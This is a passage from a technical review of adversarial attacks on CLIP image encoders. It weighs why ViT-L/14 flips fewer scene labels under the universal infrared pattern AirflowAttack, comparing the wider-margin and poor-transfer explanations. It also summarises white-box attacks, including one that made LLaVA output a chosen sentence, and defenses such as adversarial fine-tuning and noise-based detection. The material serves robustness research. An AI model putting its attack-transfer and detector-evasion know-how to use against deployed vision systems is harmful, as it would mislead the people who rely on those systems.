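| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 97.3% | 0.176 |
| RemoteCLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.6% | 98.5% | 0.077 |
| GeoRSCLIP ViT-B/32 | 51.7% | 98.8% | 0.165 |

ViT-L/14 has the lowest flip rate in both tests. The scene result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the sampling error on 9,720 images is only about half a percentage point for each model. In the caption test, ViT-L/14 kept its nearest caption on 56 images, while the other models kept theirs on 12 to 27. That difference is also larger than chance would usually produce, but it is based on a few dozen images.

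A switch between two captions of the same scene also counts as a flip, so the jump from 38.3% to 94.4% doesn't mean that the attack worked better on captions. Many of the 1,000 captions are similar, so the nearest one often leads by very little, and almost any disturbance can change which one is nearest. Flip rates on the caption test are close to the maximum for all five models, which leaves little room to see differences between them.

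The last two columns of the table may not refer to the same caption, because the model may have ranked an incorrect caption first on many clean images.

Scene flips include trivial changes, such as one published image whose label changed from "grey river" to "river". The scene names also include spelling variants, which Su and colleagues merged only when they looked at individual classes.

ViT-L/14's lead over the next most stable model is about 10 percentage points in the main test but only about 3 on a smaller set of 1,000 images with a more even mix of sources, and a lead that small could be chance with so few images. Su and colleagues reported the smaller set's flip rates by source. The average, weighted by the number of images from each source, is 48% for ViT-L/14 and between 52% and 60% for the other models. ViT-L/14 had the lowest rate on four of the five sources, but on SkyScript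 images it flipped slightly more often than OpenCLIP, 63.6% against 62.1%.

### The published cases

Su and colleagues publish before-and-after confidences for 16 images, grouped by outcome. The table shows the two groups they chose to illustrate stable or nearby labels. The last column gives the clean margins that each confidence allows under the softmax limits, assuming the classifier chose among the 169 scene names in the smaller set.

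| Clean label | Attacked label | Share of the clean class's probability left | Possible clean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach, 0.502 | beach, 0.108 | 22% | 0.01 to 5.1 |
| beach, 0.414 | beach, 0.058 | 14% | 0 to 4.8 |
| port, 0.439 | port, 0.146 | 33% | 0 to 4.9 |
| white road, 0.140 | white road, 0.046 | 33% | 0 to 3.3 |
| white roofs, 0.079 | white roofs, 0.074 | 94% | 0 to 2.7 |
| harbor, 0.209 | harbor, 0.213 | 102% | 0 to 3.8 |
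| grey river, 0.187 | river, 0.087 | at most 47% | 0 to 3.7 |
| island, 0.631 | harbor, 0.092 | at most 15% | 0.5 to 5.7 |

Clean confidence alone doesn't determine which labels flip. The island picture had the highest clean confidence of all 16 and its label still flipped, while the white road picture kept its label despite starting at 0.140.

In the island picture, harbor led after the attack with a probability of 0.092, so island kept at most that much, or 15% of its original probability. In the second beach picture, beach kept 14% of its original probability. The two results are almost the same by the attack's own measure, but only the island picture changed label, because enough of the lost probability went to harbor. In the beach picture, no other class had more than beach's 0.058, so at least 17 other classes must have shared the remaining 0.942.

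None of this shows that the stable images had wide margins. The white road's margin could have been larger than the island's or close to zero, because the published confidences are consistent with both.

The cases also don't show how common the effect is, because Su and colleagues picked them to illustrate particular outcomes. Su and colleagues don't name the backbone that produced these confidences either. Attention maps for four of the eight images come from layer 12, which is the last layer of a ViT-B/32 but also exists in a ViT-L/14, so the maps could come from either model. The beach picture's drop in confidence from 0.502 to 0.108 may therefore not have been measured on ViT-L/14.

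Of the 18 different images whose label changed in the example tables, including those with attention maps, eight became "tall buildings" and five became "church". For example, a sparse residential area with a clean confidence of 0.035 became "tall buildings" at 0.509. These examples are again selected, but they suggest that the airflow texture pulls many images toward the same few classes. If so, whether a beach image keeps its label may depend much more on its lead over "tall buildings" than on its lead over "island".

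### Do wider margins explain the result?

Su and colleagues write that the result "may indicate wider retrieval margins" in ViT-L/14, but add that "we do not test this directly". In the appendix, they state as fact that the attack is less effective on scenes with a large clean margin, especially for ViT-L/14, but they report no margins there.

The idea is reasonable. *RemoteCLIP* (2023) found that larger CLIP models are better at matching remote-sensing images with their captions, even without extra training on such images. A model that ranks the right caption first more often may also score it further above the others. But retrieval accuracy only measures whether the right caption ranks first, so the gap in scores could still be small.

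The argument for wide margins is that ViT-L/14 lost the most similarity but flipped the least, so its margins must have been wider. This assumes that a fall of 0.1 in cosine means the same in every model, which is doubtful. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, generally saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The same images and captions can span a wider or narrower range in other models, and further training can change that range. RemoteCLIP has the same architecture as the surrogate, but its cosine fell by only about half as much (0.077 against 0.149), and it flipped slightly more captions.

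Models with different logit scales also turn the same drop in cosine similarity into different drops in the logit. Su and colleagues use the scale that comes with each model and don't report the values.

The size of the drop is also a problem. At a logit scale of 100, a drop of 0.223 in cosine lowers a caption's logit by 22.3. If the rival captions' scores did not change, the leading caption would need a lead of more than 0.223 on the clean image to stay first, which is over half the range that Hessel and colleagues observed. A lead that large would give a confidence above 0.999999 even with 999 rivals tied for second place. The published scene confidences are much lower. The highest, 0.631, allows a lead of at most 5.7 logits, or 0.057 in cosine.

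These figures come from scene prompts and an unnamed backbone, so they are only a rough guide to ViT-L/14's captions. Still, margins wide enough to absorb the average loss seem implausible. So where ViT-L/14 kept its caption, either the image lost much less similarity than average or the rival captions lost nearly as much as the leading one. The second could happen if the pattern made the image less similar to every caption, because lowering all the cosines by the same amount would not change their ranking.

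### Poor transfer as a rival explanation

The surrogate and three of the other models are ViT-B/32s, and ViT-L/14 is the only model in the test with a different architecture. An attack tuned to one architecture is often weaker on another, so ViT-L/14 would probably have come last even if its margins were no wider than the other models'.

The scene flip rates fit this explanation well, because they fall with each step away from the surrogate. The surrogate had the highest rate, at 54.2%, followed by GeoRSCLIP at 51.7% and RemoteCLIP at 50.6%. *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (2025) describes both projects as fine-tuning CLIP on remote-sensing images, so these two models may well have started from the surrogate's original weights. OpenCLIP, which has the same architecture as the surrogate but was trained separately, had a rate of 47.9%,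 and ViT-L/14 had the lowest, at 38.3%. With five models, the order could be a coincidence, and the surrogate ranks only third in the caption test.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) found a similar decline when it tested adversarial patches on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. OpenVLA completed between 33% and 41% of its tasks on average, depending on the attack's objective, when the patches were computed on its direct ancestor, and 44% to 45% when they were computed on a model with the same language component but a different image encoder. Patches from a model that shares neither component had little more effect than random patches. Sharing the image encoder therefore seems to matter, although this comparison involves only three surrogates and a very different task.

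A model can also resist a perturbation computed on another model without having any defense. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports that ALIGN, an image-text model whose architecture is quite different from CLIP's, keeps some ability to recognize images with perturbations computed on CLIP. This result is little indication of how well ALIGN would resist a perturbation computed on ALIGN itself.

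Poor transfer could still explain the result, even though the main objection is that ViT-L/14 had the largest fall in cosine, because an attack can move an embedding a long way without moving it in the intended direction. The optimizer shaped the pattern to lower the clean class's probability on the surrogate. On ViT-L/14, the same pattern may mostly act as an unfamiliar texture that lowers the similarity to every caption. If all the similarities fell a lot but the gaps between them changed little, that would produce the combination that Su and colleagues observed.

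It is unclear whether the scene test used only a pattern computed on the surrogate. Su and colleagues state that the optimizer had access only to the surrogate, but their appendix lists a separate batch size for ViT-L/14 and says that they optimized and evaluated the five models in parallel. This may refer to evaluation alone. If Su and colleagues did compute a separate pattern on ViT-L/14 for the scene test, poor transfer can't explain the 38.3% for that model. The caption test doesn't have this ambiguity, because they state that its one pattern came from ViT-B/32.

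### Patterns that no model helped to design

Su and colleagues also tested four infrared disturbances that don't use any model's gradients. Turbulence shifts pixels by up to about 5.5 positions, varies their brightness and blurs the image. Stripe noise imitates the bands that some sensors produce. Hot and cold blocks are smooth bright or dark blobs, and sensor drift is a slow change in brightness across the image. Because these disturbances aren't tuned to a surrogate model, poor transfer can't explain how ViT-L/14 responds to them.

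| Pattern | Scene labels flipped, ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 models, range | ViT-B/32 models, average | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence | 36.9% | 28.8% to 36.1% | 32.8% | +4.1 |
| Stripe noise | 28.2% | 37.8% to 41.3% | 39.2% | −11.0 |
| Hot and cold blocks | 25.2% | 28.5% to 31.8% | 30.2% | −5.0 |
| Sensor drift | 24.9% | 25.9% to 32.1% | 28.4% | −3.5 |
| AirflowAttack | 38.3% | 47.9% to 54.2% | 51.1% | −12.8 |

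Three of the four disturbances flipped ViT-L/14 less often than any ViT-B/32 model, which is the best evidence in the paper that ViT-L/14 is itself somewhat more stable. Stripe noise alone produced a gap almost as large as AirflowAttack's. But the fourth disturbance, turbulence, flipped ViT-L/14 more often than any other model. Wide margins should reduce flips under all four, unless turbulence also moves ViT-L/14's logits unusually far. Only turbulence displaces and blurs detail, and a model with 14-pixel patches may rely more on fine detail than one with 32-pixel patches. Su and colleagues didn't test this.

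Averaged over the four disturbances, ViT-L/14's flip rate is about 4 points below that of the ViT-B/32 models. Under AirflowAttack, the gap is 13 points. Poor transfer may explain the extra 9 points, but this is only a rough guess because the gaps vary widely between individual disturbances.

On the ViT-B/32 models, AirflowAttack flipped 9.3 to 14.7 points more labels than the strongest disturbance for each model, but on ViT-L/14 it flipped only 1.4 points more. The small gain on ViT-L/14 seems to reflect the strength of turbulence, which affects this model unusually strongly, rather than a failure of the attack's tuning. Measured against stripe noise, the gain on ViT-L/14 is 10.1 points, about the same as for the other models.

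A better baseline would be the airflow texture before the optimizer tunes it to lower confidence. Su and colleagues tried this on the surrogate with a separate set of 416 images. Versions driven mainly by the texture flipped 38.5% and 39.5% of labels, compared with 47.9% for the full attack, so tuning added about 9 percentage points. They don't report these figures for ViT-L/14. If the untuned texture flipped ViT-L/14's labels about as often as the tuned one, the tuning didn't transfer. If the untuned texture flipped far fewer labels on ViT-L/14 than on the surrogate, some of ViT-L/14's stability is unrelated to transfer.

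### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The experiment already produces most of the missing evidence, because each model computes a full set of scene logits for every image before and after the attack. From these logits, a researcher can calculate the clean margin and how much of it the attack removed. ViT-L/14 should have larger clean margins if the wide-margin explanation is correct, and the attack should have removed less of them if the transfer explanation is correct.

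Kalita and Singh point out that measuring the margin and the logit change on the same pair of images can't test their flip inequality, because the algebra guarantees that it holds. A useful test has to compare the sizes of the margins and logit changes across models, not just check whether large margins prevented flips.

The analysis in *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) could serve as a template, though it addresses a different problem, the quantization of reward models. Reward models score the answers of language models, and quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. This adds small errors to the scores and sometimes reverses which of two answers scores higher. The study divides each clean margin by σ, the typical size of that model's errors, and calls the result z. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the share of comparisons that flip at a given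 z is Φ(−z), which is 16% at z = 1 and 2% at z = 2. For one method of quantization, the curves of six models nearly coincided when plotted against z and lay close to this prediction. In each of the 30 combinations of model and method, at least 88.9% of the flips had a z below 2.

An attack differs from rounding errors because it pushes margins down on purpose. The formula then needs an average push, μ:

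share flipped at margin m = Φ((μ − m)/σ)

Here σ is the spread of the push across images. The following invented numbers, in logits, show why a flip rate can't distinguish between the explanations. For simplicity, all images within each row have the same clean margin.

| | Clean margin m | Average push μ | Spread σ | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ViT-B/32 model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
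| ViT-L/14, if its margins are wider | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 38% |
| ViT-L/14, if the attack transfers poorly | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 38% |

An extra 0.6 of margin has the same effect on the flip rate as a push 0.6 weaker. Seeing the logits would be enough to distinguish the two.

Margins vary across real images, so the comparison should use the whole curve of flip rate against z. If ViT-L/14's curve matches the others, its images must have larger values of z, and the next step is to check whether this comes from larger margins or a smaller σ. If ViT-L/14 flips less often than the other models at the same z, the push is weaker relative to its spread, as we would expect if the attack transfers poorly. The measured curves can be compared without assuming a normal distribution, which may fit an attack badly, particularly if the push depends on the margin.

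Another test is how often the pattern lowers the top class's lead. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that compressing a language model lowers the lead of its top word about as often as it raises it. Among words with a narrow lead, the median share of decreases was 50.4%. We would expect an even split because compression isn't designed to move the lead in either direction. An attack should lower the lead on its surrogate much more often than it raises it. If the share of decreases on ViT-L/14 is close to one half, the pattern acts as undirected noise on that model, regardless of how it changes the cosines.

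Both tests should also record the gap to the class predicted after the attack. If the airflow texture pulls most images toward "tall buildings" and "church", measuring the gap to the runner-up class on the clean image could miss much of the effect.

Finally, a researcher could compute the pattern on ViT-L/14 instead. If transfer explains the difference, ViT-L/14 should then flip more often and the ViT-B/32 models less often. If ViT-L/14 still flips least, transfer can't be the reason. Su and colleagues report that computing a pattern takes four to six minutes on one graphics card, so the test is feasible. A pattern computed on several models at once would also depend less on any one architecture. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), a study of universal perturbations against CLIP, reports that transfer improves as the number of surrogates grows. To tell whether flips are rare because margins are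 wide or because the loss wasn't designed to cause them, the researcher would also need to run the ViT-L/14 experiment with the margin term switched on.

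## Do larger vision backbones resist flips?

AirflowAttack flipped 38.3% of scene labels on ViT-L/14 and at least 47.9% on every ViT-B/32 model. But attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image from the model's own gradients change nearly every correct label on both small and large CLIP models. Larger models often resist weaker attacks better, though two models of the same size can differ by 20 percentage points.

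### White-box attacks fitted to each image

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, running AutoAttack's cross-entropy and targeted DLR attacks for 100 iterations each. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.9% to 0.0%. Accuracy also fell to 0.0% on 12 of the other datasets and to 0.1% on the last, a collection of sketches. At 4/255, it was 0.0% on all 14 datasets.

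Practically no image had a wide enough clean margin to keep its label. One of the datasets was STL-10, where ViT-L/14 has only ten classes to choose from and labels 99.3% of clean images correctly. If wide margins could protect the model at this budget, some of those images should have kept their labels.

More recently, *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an even smaller budget, 1/255, in a ten-step PGD attack on ViT-B/16, whose patch size is between those of the other two models. A budget of 1/255 is the smallest possible for images saved in ordinary files. The model's average accuracy over 16 datasets under this attack was 1.0%.

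*TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ViT-B/32 had an average accuracy over 14 datasets of 8.37% under attack at 1/255 and 6.57% at 8/255. On STL-10, its accuracy at 8/255 was still 31.43%. The attack was probably too weak, so these results don't show that ViT-B/32 is more robust than the larger ViT-L/14, which had 0.0% accuracy at 2/255. A budget of 8/255 allows every perturbation that 1/255 allows, so accuracy shouldn't rise with the larger budget if the search is thorough. But it rose from 3.95% to 10.10% on photos of food and from 2.72% to 4.91% on photos of pets.

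The number of rounds also affects how robust a model appears. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5, a chat model that uses ViT-L/14 to process images. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 2/255, they made it output an exact sentence of their choice in all 150 attempts. With 500 rounds, the attack was much less successful, so an evaluator who stopped there would have overestimated the model's robustness.

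*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests the CLIP models ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 in the same way, but as measures of how similar images look rather than as classifiers. Under attack, agreement with people's judgments fell from 85.1% to at most 0.1% for ViT-B/32 and from 81.7% to 0.0% for ViT-L/14.

Scores this close to zero can't show which size is more robust. Ranking the two would require finding the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted class. That perturbation may be smaller than 1/255.

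### Larger transformers under a mild white-box attack

The idea that larger vision transformers are more robust goes back at least to *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021). The paper compared vision transformers with ResNets, an older type of network, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each model was first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or about 300 million images, then trained further on ImageNet, so these are ordinary classifiers rather than CLIP models.

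The budget was 1/255. One attack took a single step, and the other was PGD with eight steps, each one eighth of the budget. PGD could therefore use the full budget on a pixel only if it pushed that pixel in the same direction every time. The attacks left enough accuracy to rank the models. Larger models and those with more training data tended to be more robust. Among the models with the most training data, the benefit of size leveled off under PGD above about 300 million parameters.

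This test compares only two sizes of transformer. Bhojanapalli and colleagues left out their largest transformer because it takes images of a different size. The largest one they tested was ViT-L, with 307 million parameters, so only ResNets were tested well above 300 million. The results are also accuracies, not flip rates, so a larger model may keep more correct labels partly because it started with more.

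More parameters didn't always help. With only 1.3 million training images, larger transformers were no more robust than smaller ones to common corruptions such as noise and blur.

Patch size also affected robustness in another test, where the attacker tried 2,511 combinations of shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Transformers with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than ResNets of similar size, while those with 16-pixel patches mostly matched them. ViT-L/14's smaller patches could therefore give it an advantage over ViT-B/32 that is unrelated to its number of parameters.

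### XSPA: four CLIP models under a sparse attack

*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker to two thin diagonal lines that form an X. On a 384 × 384 image, the lines cover 1,532 pixels, about 1% of the total. Each can change a lot, by about 64 steps out of 255 by default. The loss includes the logit margin, so the attack directly optimises for flips. Other terms pull the image towards the captions of a wrong class and away from those of the right one.

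The main test used 80 classes and 300 photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP are other groups' versions of CLIP, and ViT-G/14 is the largest of the four models.

| | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, % | 97 | 98 | 93 | 98 |
| Accuracy under attack, % | 30.00 | 60.67 | 40.67 | 63.71 |
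| Fall in percentage points | 67.00 | 37.33 | 52.33 | 34.29 |

The smallest model lost the most accuracy and the largest lost the least. But the accuracy gap between the two ViT-L/14 models grew from 5 points on clean images to 20 under attack, and their different training probably explains most of that increase. Meta-CLIP's ViT-L/14 and the much larger ViT-G/14 differ by only 3 points.

Hu and colleagues don't clearly state which surrogate they used for this test. In their follow-up experiments, they computed the attack on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. If they did the same here, the 30.00% is a white-box result and the other three are transfer results, so the smallest model would probably have come last even if size had no effect.

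Three larger test sets give a different order. The table shows attack success rates in percent, so lower is better for the model.

| | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 300 images | 70.00 | 39.33 | 59.33 | 36.29 |
| COCO, 1,000 images | 62.12 | 53.13 | 79.01 | 29.40 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 images | 97.55 | 98.19 | 99.58 | 84.73 |
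| ImageNet-R, 1,000 images | 66.89 | 54.34 | 73.56 | 56.48 |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did worse than the smaller ViT-B/16 on all three larger sets. It was 17 points worse on the 1,000 COCO photos, although it was 11 points better on the set of 300. ViT-G/14 had the best result on three of the four sets, which is some evidence that size helps. But it is a single model with its own training method, so its size may not be the reason.

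These figures aren't flip rates. On the first set, the success rate is 100 minus the accuracy under attack, so it includes images that the model got wrong before the attack. The percentages on the larger sets have too many decimal places to be shares of 1,000 images, so perhaps they cover only images that the model first labeled correctly. ViT-G/14's 63.71% isn't a possible share of 300 images either, so its result may come from a different number of photos.

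XSPA is also not the strongest attack of its kind. When Hu and colleagues instead chose the 1,532 pixels with the largest gradients in each image, the error rate on ViT-B/16 rose from 86.8% to 94.8%. A model that resists the X may therefore still fail when the attacker can choose the pixels.

Under a comparison attack that adds artificial shadows, accuracy did not rise consistently with backbone size. On the 300 photos, ViT-B/16 had 84% accuracy, Meta-CLIP's ViT-L/14 had 82%, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had 79% and ViT-G/14 had 95%.

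*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) isolates the effect of training more directly by comparing four ViT-L/14 models that it describes as identical in architecture but trained on different data. The distortions are fixed and don't depend on any model's gradients. Success rates ranged from 10.8% to 16.1% for a change of hue and from 13.6% to 20.5% for a black background. Two of the models, versions of Meta-CLIP trained on different amounts of data, differed by only 1.6 points for hue and 1.5 for the black background. The selection of the data seems to matter more here than the amount.

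### Transfer between model sizes

If ViT-L/14 does well only because attackers use small surrogates, a large surrogate should remove its advantage. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP models on Food-101, a set of food photos, after attacks computed on different surrogates. The results come from *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023). LAION is an organization that has trained its own CLIP models, and the H in ViT-H/14 stands for Huge.

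| Surrogate | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0% | 6.7% | 18.4% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 together | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

ViT-L/14 looks the most robust when the attack uses the small surrogate. With a surrogate pair that includes a large model, its accuracy drops to 1.0%, level with the others. The pair's training data also differed from that of OpenAI's models, so the attack worked without the target's training data. ViT-L/14's result under the first attack therefore reflects the choice of surrogate more than the model's margins. The comparison is imperfect because the second attack uses two surrogates instead of one, as well as a larger model.

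Architecture mattered more than training data under the first attack. Accuracy fell to 2.9% for LAION's ViT-B/32, which has the surrogate's architecture but different training data, and to 6.7% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

The patch grid may be part of the reason. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that perturbations computed on vision transformers line up with the borders between patches. In a 224-pixel image, the borders of 32-pixel and 14-pixel patches coincide only at the edges of the image, so a pattern fitted to one grid will line up poorly with the other. This mismatch may matter less for AirflowAttack, which keeps its pattern smooth. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found almost no transfer between transformers and ResNets, with perturbations from one type lowering the accuracy of the other by at most 2.5 points.

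ViT-L/14 offers much less protection against attacks computed on a surrogate model that uses the same image encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but combine it with different language models. Schlarmann and colleagues computed attacks on OpenFlamingo and applied them to LLaVA. These attacks lowered LLaVA's captioning score, which measures agreement with human captions, from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5. Attacks computed on LLaVA itself lowered it to 3.1.

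### False stability

An image that an attack has flipped can look more stable under random noise than a clean one. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) call this "false stability" in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. They add random noise to an image and measure the drift, which is the distance the embedding moves divided by its original length. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel, images attacked with PGD drift less than clean images, but their drift rises disproportionately once the noise is strong enough.

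Xing and colleagues suggest that the attack pushes the image into a region of the embedding space that small changes can't move it out of. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label flips, which can carry the image well past the class border. By contrast, Ngnawé and colleagues found that attacks that minimize the change needed to flip the label produce images with very small logit margins, because these images lie just across the border.

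This makes small random noise a poor test of how far a label can be trusted. If the test is whether the embedding barely changes under faint noise, an attacked image with the wrong label may pass more easily than a clean one.

Xing and colleagues use the effect to defend CLIP without retraining it:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure the drift.
2. If the drift is 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
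3. If the drift is smaller, take two gradient steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started. Average the noise and the two resulting perturbations, with about 87% of the weight on the last, and classify the image with this average added.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, show that across eight datasets with closely related classes, attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise but much more under strong noise. They found the same reversal with Gaussian noise and with changes of color and geometry, and the strength of the disturbance mattered more than its type. The reversal also held for attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

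The strength of the disturbance mattered more than its type.

Strong noise often restores the right label. When Malik and colleagues added random noise of up to 48/255 to every image and used no other defense, the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack was 63.0%, not far below the 65.7% of Xing and colleagues' method. The average rose to 71.4% when Malik and colleagues used drift under strong noise to decide which images needed Xing and colleagues' method.

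Wang and colleagues detect attacks from a shift in the model's internal activations. They measured the average shift on 1,000 attacked ImageNet images and edited one layer to respond strongly to it. Their defense, which also corrects the images it flags, raised average accuracy under attack from 1.0% to 52.3%. But Xing and colleagues point out that attackers have broken earlier defenses of this kind by designing attacks around them, so such figures may not hold against an attacker who knows the defense.

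### Scale and adversarial training

Training on attacked images has a much clearer effect than size. Schlarmann and colleagues compare two such methods on ViT-L/14. TeCoA, an earlier method, trains the image encoder to match attacked ImageNet images to their correct captions. FARE, their own method, needs no labels and trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original model gave the clean one. The table shows average percent accuracy on the 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

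| ViT-L/14 version | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

The architecture is the same in all three rows, and the extra training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. The two new versions are probably more robust because the same perturbation moves their embeddings less, which FARE trains for directly. Wider clean margins are an unlikely explanation, since both versions are less accurate on clean images.

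It is less clear whether a larger model gains more from this training. The study of perceptual metrics compares model sizes using two fine-tuning methods and two ways of limiting the perturbation. The scores are percentages.

| | Clean | Limit on each pixel | Limit on total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, first method | 91.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L/14, first method | 87.2 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| ViT-B/32, second method | 91.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
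| ViT-L/14, second method | 89.1 | 74.9 | 72.1 |

The smaller model did better in every column, by as much as 18 points. It also did better on clean images, but only by 2 to 4 points.

Classification results hint that larger backbones resist flips better. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains ViT-B/16 on attacked web images and their captions. The model has 33.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over 14 datasets. The FARE version of the larger ViT-L/14 has 45.9% at 2/255. But the two studies differ in training data, method and attack, so the gap can't be attributed to model size.

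Adversarial training also doesn't protect against every kind of difficult image. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 image-text models on inputs that mislead without any computed perturbation. The adversarially trained CLIP models had 34.17% accuracy on a set of unaltered but difficult photos and 31.6% on photos of objects with misleading words attached. Ordinary CLIP was more accurate on both.

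### Margins measured on CLIP

Ma, Cheng and colleagues measured margins directly on attacked images, not clean ones, using a ViT-B/32 that they had fine-tuned with TeCoA. They define the logit margin the other way round, as the highest cosine similarity to a wrong class minus the cosine similarity to the correct one, so a positive value means the predicted label is wrong.

Ma, Cheng and colleagues first compared each image's margin at 1/255, the budget used in training, with its margin at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The wrong class gained on the correct one as the budget grew, and this gain was roughly the same in each round of training. They call this a stable offset.

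Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correct class leads by 0.05 in cosine similarity at an attack budget of 1/255, and that raising the budget to 8/255 reduces this lead by 0.08. The wrong class then leads by 0.03. If training widened the lead at 1/255 to 0.09 and the reduction stayed the same, the correct class would still lead by 0.01 at 8/255. Training against the small budget could therefore protect against larger ones.

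They also prove that, if the encoder is smooth enough, the offset should be roughly the difference between the two budgets multiplied by the margin's gradient. A model with a steep gradient therefore loses even a large margin quickly.

They also found that, at 8/255, the strongest rival class had a smaller lead over the correct class when the two classes' captions were more similar. The Pearson correlation was −0.685, and the Spearman rank correlation was −0.651.

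Geometry alone could produce part of this correlation. An image's cosine similarities to two captions can't differ by more than the distance between the captions' embeddings. That distance is 0.63 for captions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, but only 0.32 at a similarity of 0.95. Similar classes must therefore have small gaps, whichever class scores higher, on clean images as well as attacked ones. Ma, Cheng and colleagues conclude that similar classes lose more of their margin under attack, but the correlation is with the gap after the attack, not with how much the attack changed it.

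Their training method requires an extra lead for the correct class. The text describes this lead as larger for similar classes, but the printed formula, 0.1 × (1 − similarity), makes it smaller. The lead is 0.05 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.8.

The method still helped in their tests. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding it to TeCoA raised accuracy under attack from 7.06% to 31.56%. The full system also spreads the captions' embeddings apart. Even when trained without attacked images, it averaged 11.72% accuracy at 1/255, compared with 0.87% for TeCoA trained the same way. These gains suggest that enlarging margins can make a given backbone more robust. Their size is uncertain, though, because they come from PGD attacks in the same study in which accuracy sometimes rose with the attack budget.

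All these measurements come from one model size. No published study appears to measure both clean margins and flips across CLIP model sizes, so the claim that ViT-L/14 resists flips because of its wide margins remains untested. Studies of CLIP's robustness tend to use one size. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) use ViT-B/32 as their main model to match earlier work, while Schlarmann and colleagues chose ViT-L/14 because LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use it.

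## Evidence in one object and evidence spread over a scene

Su and colleagues offer another explanation for why some labels survive AirflowAttack, their universal infrared pattern. They argue that the pattern disturbs the broad texture and layout that identify a scene but leaves compact, high-contrast objects recognizable. A storage tank would therefore keep its label where a desert would not. Their results tend to support this, although the scores they use favor objects. Attacks computed directly on the target model disrupt both kinds of evidence, and compact evidence is easier to disrupt when the attack covers the object.

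### How a scene gets its label

Oliva and Torralba (2001) showed that a computer can sort scenes by a few properties of their overall layout, such as openness and roughness, without identifying any objects. Objects can also indicate the scene, as airplanes do for an airport. Zhou and colleagues (2015) found that a network trained only to name scenes had developed internal units that respond to particular objects. A classifier can therefore base a scene label on layout, objects or both.

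A rough model shows why the location of the evidence might matter. Suppose a classifier cuts a picture into 49 patches, as ViT-B/32 does, and its logit margin is the sum of the patches' contributions. A picture of a beach and a picture of a storage tank both have a margin of 2. Each patch of the beach picture contributes about 0.04, while the one patch that contains the tank contributes the whole margin in the other picture. The table shows the margin after three hypothetical attacks, and a negative margin means that the label has changed.

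| Attack | Beach | Storage tank |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the patch that contributes most | 1.96 | 0 |
| Weakens the correct class by 0.05 in every patch that supports it | −0.45 | 1.95 |
| Strengthens a rival class by 0.05 in every patch | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The tank is safer only if a faint pattern mainly weakens evidence for the correct class. If the pattern adds evidence for another class across the whole image, keeping the tank recognizable doesn't help. AirflowAttack may do both, since many of its published examples change the prediction to "tall buildings" or "church". Real transformers also mix information between patches, so the patches' contributions don't simply add up.

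### Six models that answer questions

Su and colleagues applied the pattern to the inputs of six models that give text answers to questions about images. GeoChat and H2RSVLM specialize in remote sensing, and the other four are general-purpose. Su and colleagues asked the models for the main scene type and scored the share of answers that matched the label. They also asked for a list of the main objects or land-cover elements, which they scored with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the model listed).

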